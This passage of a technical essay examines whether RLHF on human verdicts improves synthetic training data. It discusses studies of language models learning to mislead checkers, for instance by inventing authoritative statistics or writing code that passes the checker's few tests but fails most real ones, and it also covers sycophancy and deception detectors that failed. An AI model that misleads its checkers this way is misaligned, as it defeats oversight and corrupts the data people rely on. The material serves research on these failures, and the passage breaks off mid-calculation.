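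Collecting new human verdicts in each round would catch this, because anyone who compares 1913 with the passage will reject the item. New verdicts don't help when the human checkers make the same mistake as the reward model.

### Checkers who approve wrong answers

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested this with real checkers. They used PPO to train two models of about seven billion parameters. One answered two-choice questions from QuALITY, a reading test whose passages average about 5,000 tokens, and argued for its answers. The other wrote programs for APPS, a set of coding problems with about 34 automatic tests each. Wen and colleagues could compare approval with correctness because QuALITY has an answer key from untimed readers and APPS programs can be run against the full set of tests.

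The QuALITY experiments used two reward models, one trained on people's judgments of similar arguments and the other on general preferences from ChatBotArena, a website where users compare chatbots' replies. For APPS, there were too few human judgments to train a reward model. A pilot study had shown that people mostly checked programs with two or three simple tests, so the reward was 1 if a program passed the two easiest tests.

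Thirty-five experienced readers then checked the answers, with three minutes for each, and ten programming students checked the programs, with ten minutes for each. The readers could consult the passage, and the students could run the code. Both groups earned more for correct verdicts and didn't know which version of the model they were judging. Changes in approval are in percentage points.

| Task and reward | Change in approval | Checkers' error rate | False acceptance rate |
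|---|---|---|---|
| QuALITY, judgments of arguments | +6.0 | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| QuALITY, general preferences | +9.4 | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| APPS, two easiest tests | +14.3 | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Correctness barely changed. *The Policy Cliff* (2025), a theoretical paper on rewards, gives a change of −1.8 points for the version with general preferences. With the other QuALITY reward, the checkers ended up wrong more than half the time.

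The false acceptance rates cover only questions that both versions of the model got wrong, so they don't reflect a shift towards harder questions. They can still reflect a shift towards errors that are harder to see. The trained model invented statistics that sounded authoritative and argued consistently for one answer, whereas the original sometimes switched from defending one option to defending the other. In one case, the trained model's program passed every test its checker wrote but only 27% of the full test set. The original model's program passed 58% of the full set but failed the checker's first test.

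Wen and colleagues also trained the models directly on true correctness. Correctness rose, and checkers approved wrong answers much less often than after the ordinary training, but overall approval rose only slightly or fell. On QuALITY, the reward ignored the arguments, so they remained unconvincing and many checkers marked themselves unsure. A data generator can therefore improve while its approval rate stays flat.

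### Problems with the experiment

Fluri, Chandna and Carroll examined the study's code and found that the model usually had no chance of being right in the reading task (*Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, ICLR Blogposts). As first published, the study looks like a case in which the model could have been right and the checkers missed its errors.

The training script cut each story to under 500 tokens. GPT-4o compared the cut and full versions and judged that 86% to 88% of the questions could no longer be answered. Both reward models scored the arguments without access to the story. The model couldn't learn to answer correctly and the reward models couldn't have identified correct answers, so the training could only reward persuasive arguments. When Fluri and colleagues repeated the training, the model chose the same letter for about 98% of its answers.

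They then reran the version with general preferences, using the newer Llama 3.1, full stories for both models and some smaller changes. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas in the original experiment it had stayed near 50%. In a further run with the new model but without the full stories, accuracy stayed close to chance. The missing text therefore explains most of the difference, but not all of it, because even without the full stories, accuracy no longer fell while the reward rose.

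The criticism is strong but limited, because Fluri and colleagues reran only one of the three setups and didn't repeat the human study. They also accept that training on human approval creates an incentive to mislead. In the programming task, the script cut about a third of the prompts and limited programs to 384 tokens, which may itself have encouraged dense code. These faults are milder, and nobody has fixed them and rerun the task. Wen and colleagues replied that limited information was part of the design, since people with little time can't check long documents either.

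That reply is partly convincing for checkers but not for the generator, which a developer would normally give the whole document. The experiment is therefore good evidence about a generator that lacks the information it needs and is judged on how convincing it sounds. A data pipeline that silently truncates long documents would create that situation. The experiment is weak evidence that RLHF has this effect when the generator and the reward model both have the source. *The Policy Cliff* uses the original figures to illustrate its theory that a flawed reward can make a model jump to a different strategy, so that illustration is now weaker too.

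Later research on chat assistants is consistent with the original claim. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) compared models before and after RLHF. The share of replies with a perfect rating rose to over 80%, but four kinds of misleading language also became more frequent: empty rhetoric, weasel words, unverified claims, and paltering (misleading people with true statements). On a test of political neutrality, the increases in such language ranged from about 4% to 10%. These four are faults of emphasis and candour, so their frequency is weak evidence of how often a generator would attach the wrong label to a claim.

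*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) explains that if people tend to prefer replies that agree with them, the reward model learns to score agreement highly, and training then makes the LLM more likely to agree, even with false premises. A data generator could similarly learn to agree with its checkers instead of a user. If most checkers believe a misconception, claims that repeat it will earn a higher reward than claims that correct it.

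### The effect on a dataset

A rise in false acceptance as large as the one in the reading task would seriously harm a dataset. Suppose 60% of a generator's items are correct both before and after training, and checkers accept 90% of the correct ones. With a false acceptance rate of 41.0%, they accept 54 correct items and about 16 wrong ones out of every 100 items. At 65.1%, they accept the same 54 and 26 wrong ones. The approval rate rises from 70% to 80%, while the share of accepted items that are correct falls from 77% to 67%.

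Better generation can make up for this. If training also raised the share of correct items from 60% to 70%, the accepted set would be about as accurate as before. The 23-point gain in the corrected reading experiment would be more than enough if it carried over to data generation. Both measurements are needed because neither approval nor false acceptance alone shows whether the dataset got better.

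### Making errors easier to see

Giving checkers more time helps only if they use it to examine what matters. Someone reading 250 words a minute would need about a quarter of an hour for an average QuALITY passage, but Wen and colleagues allowed three minutes. The untimed readers who set the answer key show that people can answer these questions with enough time. However, the programming students made more mistakes on the trained model's programs, even though they spent slightly longer on them and wrote slightly more tests. One of the reading task's reward models was trained on data from people with no time limit, but this didn't help because the model's input left out the story.

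Three minutes is plenty of time to check the footbridge claims if the standard requires checkers to write out the subtraction. If 60% of items are correct and checkers accept 90% of those, the false acceptance rate must be about 7% for the accepted set to be 95% correct. That is far below any rate in the results table above.

An AI critic could point out the subtraction error to checkers. Suppose its help leads them to reject half of the wrong items they would otherwise have accepted, along with 5% of the correct ones. In the example above, the accepted set would improve from 67% correct to 80%. Other aids include debate, in which two models argue for opposite verdicts, and decomposition, in which a model breaks the task into steps that a person can check one by one.

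The evidence on these aids is mixed. On difficult reading questions, *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (Parrish and colleagues, 2022) and *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan and colleagues, 2024) reach opposite conclusions about whether debate helps. Wen and colleagues note that most research on such aids doesn't test them on subtle, misleading errors, and they don't test any aids themselves. Once a critic's comments influence the verdicts used for training, the generator can also improve its reward by making errors that the critic misses, so the developer would have to keep measuring the critic's accuracy on new output.

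Detecting deception from a model's internal activity looks less promising. Earlier researchers trained a detector this way, and it almost perfectly identified flawed programs from a model deliberately trained to write them. When Wen and colleagues tried a similar detector on their RLHF-trained model, it did little better than guessing.

Another approach is to train the generator to write items that are easy to check. The trained model's wrong programs had fewer separate functions and more tangled logic than the original's, which forced checkers to rely on a few tests. A reward for simple structure would discourage this. The fact-checking generator could be required to quote the two sentences it used and write "1958 − 1931 = 27" beside the label. A script can then confirm that the quotations are in the passage and the arithmetic is correct. The script can't detect a quotation that is accurate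 but irrelevant, and the trained model in the reading task also picked out misleading passages from the story. The checker would therefore have less to do, but would still need to judge whether the quotations support the label.

None of these measures shows how many errors still get through. The slower expert check of a random sample can, if the sample includes accepted items from each version of the generator and the experts don't know which version wrote each item. They should judge each claim before reading the generator's argument for it. They would need about 370 items from each version to have a four-in-five chance of detecting a fall from 77% to 67% correct. A sample of 50 would probably miss it. The developer should also keep these verdicts out of the training data or draw a new sample for the next audit.

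People can find some faults without an expert. Fluri and colleagues report that in the reading task, the initial checkpoint that Wen and colleagues released already gave the same letter for 88.5% of its answers. Counting the answers before training would have been enough to show that something was wrong.

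## Good items and good datasets

Suppose a generator writes "The Osk footbridge reopened within five years of the flood" a thousand times, each time with the right passage and label. A checker who reads the claims one at a time has no reason to reject any of them, so approval and correctness both reach 100%. A fact-checking model trained on this dataset would learn only about that one claim, and since every label is "supported", it might also learn to call everything supported.

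This is a counterexample to the fourth premise, that better items make a better dataset. No real generator is this repetitive, so the practical questions are how much more repetitive feedback training makes a generator and how to counteract that.

### Properties of a set

Variety is how much the items differ from one another. One way to measure it is to sort the items into kinds and compute the effective number of kinds,

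exp(−Σ *p* log *p*)

where *p* is the share of each kind. Ten equally common kinds give 10. A set of refuted claims in which 90% have a wrong year, 5% a wrong place and 5% a false comparison gives about 1.5, although it contains three kinds.

Coverage is how well a dataset represents real-world cases, so a varied dataset can still have poor coverage. For example, if people who misreport local history mostly get causes wrong, a thousand claims with every sort of wrong number won't prepare the downstream model for those mistakes.

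Difficulty depends on the downstream model as well as the item. The model learns little from claims it already labels correctly, so the dataset needs enough claims that the model still gets wrong. Realism is how closely the mix of items and their wording match the cases the model will be used on. Even if each claim is natural English, the dataset as a whole can repeat words from its passages far more often than human writers would.

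Judging items one at a time can't guarantee any of these. If a dataset's score is the average of its items' scores, replacing every item with a copy of the highest-scoring one never lowers the score. A thousand copies of the highest-scoring possible item would therefore score at least as well as any other dataset, however careful the checkers are.

Difficulty is a partial exception, because a checker can often tell that an item is hard. But training on checkers' verdicts may still make the items easier. Suppose half of a generator's claims are easy and half are hard, all of them are correct, and hurried checkers accept 95% of the easy ones and 80% of the hard ones. If the reward is the chance of acceptance and β is 0.25, the best possible generator produces exp(0.15/0.25), or about 1.8, easy claims for every hard one, and the share of hard claims falls from 50% to about 35%.

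### Evidence of narrowing

Most of the evidence on variety comes from ordinary RLHF and from finished chat models. Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*, compared versions of a 7-billion-parameter model after supervised fine-tuning and after PPO. They sampled 16 outputs for each of 500 inputs and measured variety by distinct word sequences, similarity of meaning, and how often sentences contradicted or implied one another. RLHF made the outputs for a single input much more alike. It also made outputs for different inputs more alike on some measures, though less so. However, the RLHF version did better than the fine-tuned one on unfamiliar inputs, such as news articles after training on Reddit posts.

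The smaller effect matters more for the fact-checking data, because the generator gets a new passage each time and writes only a few claims about it. Those claims will be about different bridges and leases, but they may have the same kind of error.

Using several generators may add less variety than a developer would hope. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) gave 25 models 100 open-ended requests and sampled 50 replies from each model to each request. They scored how similar the replies were in meaning, with 1 for identical replies. In 79% of cases, one model's replies to the same request had an average similarity above 0.8. Between different models, the average ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. When asked for a metaphor about time, most models compared it to a river.

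These figures overstate the problem because any two replies to the same request share a topic and a format, as Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) point out in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* Among pairs of replies that expressed different ideas, 20% to 32% still had a similarity above 0.8. Pairs in the original study exceeded that level two to three times as often, so some sameness remains after the correction. Nobody collected human replies for comparison. Schaeffer and colleagues did find the river metaphor in 80.5% of the 750 replies they gathered from 15 newer models. When they kept only the replies that offered a single metaphor, the effective number of metaphors was 1.86.

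For a data generator, one possible cause is that judges prefer typical items. In *BARE*, Zhu, Asawa and colleagues (2025) showed GPT-4o one synthetic item and three real ones and asked it to pick the worst. Random guessing would pick a real item 75% of the time. On some tasks, when the synthetic item came from a chat-tuned model, GPT-4o picked a real item much more often than that, so it judged the synthetic items to be better. Zhu and colleagues suggest that real data contains unusual items, which the judge mistakes for bad ones. Human checkers with a written standard may do better than an LLM judge, but if they have even a slight preference for typical items, the reward model will learn it.

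Reward models are also less reliable where people's tastes differ. Jiang and colleagues collected 25 human judgments for each example and found that reward models matched human ratings less closely on replies that annotators disagreed about, even among replies of similar overall quality. In a fact-checking dataset, this problem mostly affects judgments of wording, because the passage determines the label.

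### What narrow data costs the downstream model

*BARE* is useful because it trains a model on the generated data, which none of the text projects that trained on human judgments did. Zhu and colleagues generated data with the base version of Llama 3.1 70B, which has only learned to continue text, and with the chat-tuned version. When each wrote 500 posts for internet discussion groups and chose the topics itself, the base model covered 19 of 20 topics and the tuned model covered 14. The base model's items were also usually less alike, but more of them were faulty.

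Zhu and colleagues then combined the two. The base model drafted an item, and a tuned model corrected the draft while keeping its idea. For school math problems, they trained a small model on 1,000 items from each method and tested it on 500 real problems.

| Source of the training problems | Accuracy of the small model |
|---|---|
| No training | 21.8% |
| Tuned model | 17.8% |
| Base model | 22.5% |
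| Tuned model, corrected by tuned model | 25.4% |
| Base model, corrected by tuned model | 29.8% |
| Tuned model, corrected by GPT-4o | 30.8% |
| Base model, corrected by GPT-4o | 35.8% |

(The paper also reports the 29.8% figure as 32.8%.) The first comparison goes against the premise. The tuned model wrote cleaner problems than the base model, but the small model performed worse after training on them than after training on the base model's problems, and worse than with no training at all.

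But the rest of the table supports the premise. Correcting individual items added more than seven points, whichever Llama model had written the drafts. Starting from the base model's more varied drafts added between four and five points in each of the three pairs. A gap of that size could be chance in one test of 500 questions, but it is less likely to be chance three times. So both item quality and variety helped, and here quality helped more.

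*BARE* can't show how much of the narrowing is due to learning from preferences, because the tuned Llama had also been through supervised fine-tuning. *Attributing Mode Collapse in the fine-tuning of Large Language Models* reports that supervised and reward-based steps affect variety differently. The gains also didn't extend to questions about Wikipedia articles, where the 70B combination did no better than the tuned model alone.

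### Repeated training on selected output

If one round of selection narrows a generator slightly, several rounds could narrow it a great deal. Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences*, worked out where the process ends. In their model, a person sees *K* items from the generator and picks one, with probability proportional to exp(reward). The next generator learns to imitate the picks, and the process repeats. If *p*ₜ(*x*) is the probability of item *x* in round *t*, then

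*p*ₜ₊₁(*x*) = *p*ₜ(*x*) × *H*(*x*)

where *H*(*x*) is the average, over the other *K* − 1 candidates, of

*K* exp(*r*(*x*)) / (exp(*r*(*x*)) + sum of exp(*r*) over the other candidates)

An item that beats its typical rivals has *H* above 1 and becomes more common. *H* can't exceed *K*, so choosing between only a few candidates changes the generator slowly. With very many candidates, each round multiplies an item's probability by exp(*r*(*x*)) and rescales. After *t* rounds the factor is exp(*t* × *r*(*x*)), which gives exactly the optimum of RLHF with β = 1/*t*. Ten rounds of picking favourites therefore give the same result as optimal RLHF with β = 0.1, without training a reward model or setting a penalty.

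The theorem says that the process converges on the items with the highest reward. Everything else disappears, and the surviving items keep their original proportions. It needs four assumptions:

- People's preferences stay the same in every round.
- The reward has an upper limit.
- The first generator gives some probability to items at that limit.
- Each new generator reproduces the selected items' distribution exactly.

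Ferbach and colleagues also show that the average of exp(*r*) rises in every round by an amount that depends on the variance of exp(*r*). Improvement reduces the differences in reward between the generator's items and stops when none are left.

How much this harms a dataset depends on whether acceptable claims get equal rewards. If every acceptable claim got a reward of 1 and every other claim got 0, the process would remove the bad claims and leave the mix of good ones unchanged. But a learned reward model almost never gives two claims exactly the same score. Suppose half of the acceptable claims have wrong years and half have other errors, and the reward model scores the wrong-year claims 0.2 higher even though they are no better. With many candidates per pick, wrong-year claims make up 88% of the output after ten rounds and 98% after twenty.

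Including data from a fixed reference source in each round of training stops the collapse. Ferbach and colleagues consider training each new generator on a mix of selected items and items from such a source, which can be human data or the first generator's output. In the example, if the reference source is evenly split and selected items make up 90% of each mix, the wrong-year claims level off at about 79%. If selected items make up only a third of the mix, the claims level off at 52.5%.

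A second theorem limits the drift in general. If selected items make up less than 1/*K* of the mix, the KL divergence from the reference source never exceeds −log(1 − λ(*K* − 1)), where λ is the ratio of selected to reference items. With *K* = 4 candidates per pick and one selected item for every five reference items, the limit is 0.92. Limits of this kind tend to be higher than the actual drift, and the accompanying experiments suggest that this one is.

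In those experiments, an image generator trained on ten classes of object produced 50,000 images per round, of which 2,500 were selected. When the reward was an image classifier's probability for "airplane", the output turned into airplanes. A second reward, the classifier's confidence in whichever class it rated most likely, did not target a particular class. The class proportions still became steadily more unequal, because the classifier was more confident about some classes than others. When selected images made up a third of the training mix, the proportions stayed roughly equal and the average reward still rose. If each selected image was the best of 20 candidates, the theorem would have required the share of selected images to be below 5%.

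Checkers' tastes may also change. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences* (Wei, Xie and colleagues, 2026) models preferences that drift towards whatever the generator currently produces. Without reference data, any item that starts with a large enough lead in both the output and people's tastes can end up as the only one produced. With enough reference data, the process has one stable outcome wherever it starts. A written standard with fixed example items should slow this drift, because checkers can compare a claim with the examples instead of with claims they read recently.

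Reference data protects less well against people who deliberately select badly. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data* (2025) found that a limited amount of real data did not protect an image generator from such selection.

The fact-checking loop compares favourably with all of these models because the developer would run about three rounds, not twenty, and could start each from the original generator. The theory therefore predicts the direction and mechanism of change, but the speed in practice depends on β and on the size of the reward model's arbitrary preferences.

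### Narrower output can still supply more

Training on human verdicts didn't reduce the variety of the math problems, and it increased the coverage of the cell images. But both generators initially produced many bad items that could be replaced.

Shypula, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Diversity and Quality of LLM Generated Content*, argue that variety has little practical value without quality, and propose measuring it only among outputs that are good enough to use. This can reverse a comparison between two generators. Suppose a generator writes 1,000 claims spread evenly over ten kinds, and 30% of each kind are acceptable. It supplies 30 usable claims of each kind. After training, 90% of each kind are acceptable, but one kind makes up 55% of the output and the other nine only 5% each. The output is narrower, yet it includes 495 usable claims of the common kind and 45 of each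 rare kind. A developer who keeps only 45 of the common kind has a dataset that is still evenly spread and contains 50% more usable claims than before.

That fix works only for kinds of claims the generator still writes often enough. If training had cut a rare kind to 1% of the output, the trained generator would supply only nine usable claims of that kind, and the original generator would be a better source of them.

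### Ways to keep variety

The simplest remedy is a quota. The developer lists the kinds of case the set needs and names one in each request, such as "write a claim that gives a wrong cause". Zhu and colleagues did this by asking for equal numbers of spam and legitimate emails. Feedback training can't undo a quota, because the RLHF optimum divides probability among the possible outputs for one prompt. Training can change which wrong-cause claims the generator writes, but the developer still decides how many requests ask for them. Checkers must then reject any claim that doesn't match its request, or the generator could answer every request with a claim that gives a wrong year. A quota also can't include kinds of case that nobody thought of.

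Asking for variety in general terms is less dependable. Schaeffer and colleagues found that changing the prompt reliably raised measured variety, but Zhu and colleagues had mixed results with GPT-4o. Requesting several emails in one reply lowered their average similarity from 0.57 to 0.36, close to the base model's 0.35. Telling GPT-4o to write as different characters made its math problems look as varied as the base model's, but mostly the stories around the problems varied and the mathematics changed little, which a similarity score alone would not have shown.

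A developer can also build variety into the reward. The titles of *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) and *Forty Shades of Blue* (2026), a paper on "quality-diversity alignment", suggest this approach. One simple version that fits GRPO splits the reward among similar items. Suppose the generator writes four acceptable claims about the same passage, three with a wrong year and one with a false comparison. If all four earn 1, training changes nothing. Splitting the reward gives the wrong-year claims 1/3 each and leaves the comparison at 1, so the advantages are −0.58 for each wrong-year claim and 1.73 for the comparison.

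The split has to multiply the quality reward, so that a bad item gets no reward however unusual it is. If the developer added a novelty bonus instead, nonsensical items would get it too. The method also compares only items in the same group, so it can't detect when every passage in the dataset has produced the same four kinds of claim.

### A few human items

In Ferbach and colleagues' theorem, real data anchors repeated training. Ashok and May (2024), in *A Little Human Data Goes A Long Way*, found that it is also unusually valuable in the finished dataset. Their study is especially relevant because it covers fact-checking. They took four fact-checking datasets and four sets of questions about a supplied text, all written by people. They gave GPT-3.5 a few human examples and had it write synthetic items from the same texts. They then replaced human items with synthetic ones in steps, keeping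 the size of the training set fixed, and trained Llama 3 8B on each mixture.

On almost all the datasets, performance fell only slightly until 90% of the items were synthetic, then dropped sharply as the last human items were replaced. In training sets of 5,000 items, replacing just 125 synthetic items with human ones reliably improved performance over purely synthetic data. The pattern held with GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet as generators, with other downstream models, and in Arabic, Georgian and Indonesian.

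Ashok and May also estimated how many extra synthetic items would match 200 extra human ones. The median was about 16,900 for WANLI, a fact-checking set, and 6,000 for ROPES, a set of questions that require reasoning about a text. For FEVER, another fact-checking set, it was 237, because performance had already levelled off. For a set of questions about fairy tales, the mean estimate was over 280,000. They take this as a sign that human data may allow performance that no amount of synthetic data can reach.

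Lack of variety doesn't explain the gap, because the synthetic sets had fewer duplicates than the human ones in all four fact-checking datasets (5.5% against 20.3% in FEVER, for example). Quirks shared by the human training and test items don't fully explain it either. When Ashok and May trained on some fact-checking datasets and tested on another, more synthetic data still meant worse results.

Realism is a more likely explanation. The synthetic items copied more of their wording from the source text, whereas people rephrased. A model trained only on copied wording could learn to look for matching words, and it might need only a few human items to learn that this doesn't always work. That would account for the sharp drop at the end, since a model learns far more from the first hundred examples of a missing kind than from the next thousand. But Ashok and May didn't establish the cause, and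 they found no clear pattern in the downstream models' errors.

Item-by-item checking would miss faults such as copied wording. "The Osk footbridge opened in 1931" repeats the passage almost word for word, but no criterion in the short standard rules it out. Training the generator on verdicts could make copying more common, because a claim in the passage's own words is easy to check.

Ashok and May used models from 2024 or earlier as generators, and only prompted them rather than training them for the task. Newer models rephrase better, so the gap may have shrunk and the figure of 125 may not hold for them. Still, including a hundred or so human-written claims is an easy precaution, and a developer can measure its value by training the downstream model with and without them.

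### Rewarding items for what they teach

A developer can judge an item by whether training on it improves the downstream model, rather than by whether a person approves of it. This is hard because training a model on 10,000 items and testing it gives a single score, which doesn't show which items helped. Three projects use different methods to divide credit for the score among the items, and none uses human verdicts on them.

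Li, Yu and Xiong (2024), in *Montessori-Instruct*, trained the downstream model for one step on a single item and measured its loss on a set of trusted reference examples before and after. The item's influence is

*I*(*x*) = loss before − loss after

For a small step of ordinary gradient descent, this is roughly the learning rate times the dot product of the item's gradient and the reference examples' gradient. It is positive when learning the item moves the model in the same direction as learning the reference examples would.

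Li and colleagues had Llama 3 8B write 10,000 instructions with answers, and measured the influence of each. They paired helpful items with harmful ones written from the same prompt, and used DPO to train the generator on about 6,800 such pairs. They then trained a fresh copy of the downstream model, also Llama 3 8B, on 10,000 items from the improved generator. An LLM judge preferred its replies to those of a model trained on the original generator's items 54.9% of the time, or 56.8% after a second round. With data from the much stronger GPT-4o, the figure was 55.0%.

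They also tried a reward closer to approval, using GPT-4o's rating of each item from 1 to 5. This is the most direct comparison of the two aims, though it uses a machine's approval in place of a person's. Influence did slightly better, with a win rate of 54.9% and a score of 6.90 out of 10 on a test of conversation, against 53.4% and 6.73 for approval. The two were practically level on general knowledge and school math.

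This way of assigning credit doesn't solve the problem of the thousand copies. Li and colleagues measure each item's influence separately, on a downstream model in the same state, so the last copy gets as much credit as the first. They remove instructions with very similar wording before measuring, and they update the downstream model between rounds. They also warn that redundancy may grow if developers generate far more than 10,000 items.

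Thrush, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic Data for any Differentiable Target*, give credit within a whole training run. Their method, the Dataset Policy Gradient, attaches a weight *w* to each item's loss. All the weights are 1, so they don't affect the training. After the downstream model has trained on the set, the method computes how the final score would change if one item's weight rose slightly:

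reward of item *i* = ∂(final score)/∂*w*ᵢ, at *w* = 1

Computing these rewards requires differentiating through every step of the downstream model's training. The generator then learns from them with GRPO. Thrush and colleagues prove that, when the downstream model trains with small steps on large batches, this is close to rewarding the generator for the whole dataset's performance. Because an example's reward depends on what the model has already learned from the rest of the dataset, a redundant copy should earn less than the first example.

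Their experiments test how precisely data can shape a model, so the targets are strange. The generator's only instruction was to paraphrase Wikipedia articles. In one experiment, training GPT-2 on the paraphrases changed a patch of its weights into a QR code that a phone could scan. In another, the target was low loss on text in German, Spanish, French or Italian, and the generator learned to paraphrase in that language. It also learned to reproduce an arbitrary 32-character identifier that appeared nowhere in its prompt.

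The method takes a lot of computation. For the QR code, the generator wrote 98,304 paraphrases for each of 200 updates, nearly 20 million in all. With a larger downstream model, Thrush and colleagues could differentiate through only one training step. The method also failed when they replaced the usual training algorithm, Adam, with plain gradient descent in the credit calculation, which suggests that the simple dot product is too crude for such precise targets.

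Fan, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *OPTIMSYN*, leave the generator alone and train a smaller model to write instructions for it. For each source document, this model writes a rubric listing what a good question and answer should have, and a large model, Qwen3 235B, follows it. The reward is

valid × influence − 0.1 × (1 − valid)

where "valid" is 1 if the item passes automatic checks for format, triviality and safety, and 0 otherwise. Influence again compares an item's effect with that of trusted examples, but adjusts for Adam and adds up several stages of training.

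Fan and colleagues tested whether influence predicts accuracy by drawing random subsets of 2,000 and 4,000 synthetic items and training a model on each. The average influence of a subset's items explained a little over half of the variation in accuracy. Similarity in meaning between the synthetic and trusted items predicted accuracy poorly.

In history, a model trained on the finished data scored 57.0% on one test, against 52.8% for the best rival dataset. In medicine, the data came first on one test, tied on another and lost to at least one rival dataset on the remaining four. The tie was on MedQA, and that score isn't independent evidence because Fan and colleagues had also used MedQA's test questions as the trusted examples.

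### When usefulness and approval conflict

Some items pass a human check but don't improve the model trained on them. Li and colleagues' examples of items with negative influence include a correct Spanish translation of "the hotel room was comfortable and clean" and a sound 100-word explanation of artificial intelligence. Dropping such items from a training set doesn't violate any standard, so a developer can filter them using both the human check and the influence test.

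The conflict is sharper when a useful item fails the check. The German paraphrases were useful for their target, but any checker who knew the request would have rejected them. In a more ordinary case, the base model's math problems in *BARE* contained more faults than the tuned model's but were still more useful for training.

An item with a wrong label can still improve a dataset. Early in training, it can teach the model the form of an answer or draw its attention to dates. Accepting some errors can also let a dataset cover more kinds of claims. Suppose real claims are split equally among three kinds. A downstream model trained on flawless examples of one kind might get 95% of that kind right and guess on the others, for 65% overall. If training on all three kinds with a tenth of the labels wrong gives 85% on each, the flawed set is much better. This depends on the errors being scattered.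 If every claim about a bridge's age has the wrong label, the model will learn to get those claims wrong.

In these cases the errors themselves seldom help. Correcting the base model's problems raised accuracy by another seven points, and correcting the labels in the three-kind set would improve that set too. A developer who can repair a useful item should do so rather than choose between the two standards. If repair is impossible, the choice depends on how the data will be used. Wrong answers are unacceptable in a test set because they lower the scores of models that answer correctly, but a training set can still be useful with some wrong answers in it.

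Usefulness also has limits, because it is measured relative to one downstream model and one set of trusted examples. The dependence on one model seems mild, since data that Li and colleagues optimised for a 1.1-billion-parameter model also helped four larger ones. The dependence on trusted examples is more serious. If those examples share an error, the reward will favour items that repeat it. Nothing else in the *OPTIMSYN* reward would catch the problem, because its automatic checks don't test whether an answer is true.

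Another of Thrush and colleagues' experiments shows a matching weakness in human checks. They trained a generator to produce paraphrases that, when used to train GPT-2, drew the number 67 in its weights. The output still looked like normal Wikipedia paraphrases, so a person could have approved each one without suspecting what the whole set would do. An ordinary developer has no reason to aim for such an effect, but item-by-item checking won't detect it in training data from a stranger's generator.

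The two aims can share one reward. A developer could take Fan and colleagues' formula and replace "valid" with the probability that a human checker would accept the item. An item would then need both approval and influence to score well. People would also have to verify the trusted examples, since every influence score depends on them. A few hundred carefully checked human items could be the trusted examples, and a separate batch could go into the training set.

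## Training the generator or filtering its output

A developer can use a reward model trained on human verdicts without training the generator, by scoring finished items and discarding the low-scoring ones. The fifth premise is that training the generator works better or costs less than the alternatives, of which filtering takes the least extra work. No trial has compared training a text generator with filtering its output at equal cost, so the evidence comes from theory, an image generator, and models that solve problems or write programs.

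### Four uses for the same verdicts

Filtering keeps only the items that a person or a reward model accepts, without changing the generator. The pipeline in *KARL* (2026), which trains a search agent on synthetic questions, is typical of current practice. It discards malformed questions, screens the rest by how often the agent answers them correctly, and then has GPT-5-mini remove any that look ambiguous or have a wrong answer.

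Best-of-n selection also needs no training. The generator writes *n* items for the same prompt, and the developer keeps the one with the highest score. This keeps one item per passage even if all *n* are bad, so the developer may want to set a minimum score too.

Fine-tuning on accepted items trains the generator to imitate them, so more of its next batch should pass. Lambert calls this rejection sampling and notes that, like best-of-n, it starts by generating candidates and scoring them. Sun and colleagues used a similar method in the cell-image project, where they mostly had their generator imitate its own best images.

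In full RLHF, the generator also learns from rejected items, and the reward model scores fresh output throughout training.

| | Main cost of a kept item | Variety | If the standard was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filtering | Discarded attempts | Loses cases that often fail | Update the reward model, rescore stored items |
| Best-of-n | *n* attempts | Keeps every passage | Update the reward model, rescore stored items |
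| Fine-tuning on accepted items | Fewer attempts, some training | Can narrow over several rounds | Update the reward model, retrain the generator |
| Full RLHF | Fewer attempts, the most training | Can narrow, especially with a small β | Update the reward model, retrain the generator |

Filtering can skew a dataset toward easy passages even when every verdict is right. Suppose a developer has 1,000 easy passages, for which 90% of claims pass, and 1,000 hard ones, for which 30% pass. With one claim per passage, the filter keeps 900 easy items and 300 hard ones, so the hard passages shrink from half of the set to a quarter. The developer can prevent this by sampling until every passage has an accepted claim, which takes about 3.3 attempts on average for a hard passage. RLHF avoids this problem because it doesn't change how many items each passage supplies.

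The last column of the table matters most early in a project, when the standard is still changing. *Evaluation of Best-of-N Sampling Strategies for Language Model Alignment* (2025) notes that, for chat models, developers have to retrain a model when preferences change, whereas best-of-n needs only a new reward model. Filtering also lets a dataset developer return to rejected output. If checkers wrongly rejected every claim about a death because many were invented, a developer who had only filtered could recover the sound claims from storage, but a generator trained on those verdicts would have almost stopped writing claims about deaths.

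### What training can add in theory

Filtering can in principle reproduce any dataset that ideal RLHF would produce. Ideal training multiplies each item's original probability by exp(*r*(*y*)/β), then rescales. A developer gets the same mix by sampling from the reference model and keeping each item with probability

exp((*r*(*y*) − *r*_max)/β)

where *r*_max is the highest reward that any item for that prompt can earn. In the earlier example, where 60% of the items were correct and β was 0.25, this rule keeps every correct item and 13.5% of the wrong ones. The kept items are 92% correct, exactly as after ideal training, and the developer has discarded only about a third of the attempts.

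Ideal training therefore saves attempts without improving the items the developer ends up with. The saving can still be decisive when those items are rare. If the generator writes a certain kind of false comparison once in 10,000 items, a developer would need about 10,000 attempts to get each one by filtering alone.

A reward model that filters outputs well may not train a generator well. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) proves that a reward model that ranks all outputs correctly is always optimal for best-of-n filtering, but can do worse in RLHF than a less accurate one. Best-of-n uses only the order of the scores, whereas training also depends on how far apart they are.

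### Counting attempts

Getting *N* accepted items takes about *N* divided by the acceptance rate in attempts. At the cell-image project's acceptance rates of 21% before training and 75% after it, 10,000 accepted images would take about 47,600 attempts with the original generator and 13,300 with the trained one. Training would therefore save over 1,100 hours of checking if a person spends two minutes on each image, but only computation if the reward model does the checking.

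The number of attempts saved per accepted item is

1/(acceptance before) − 1/(acceptance after)

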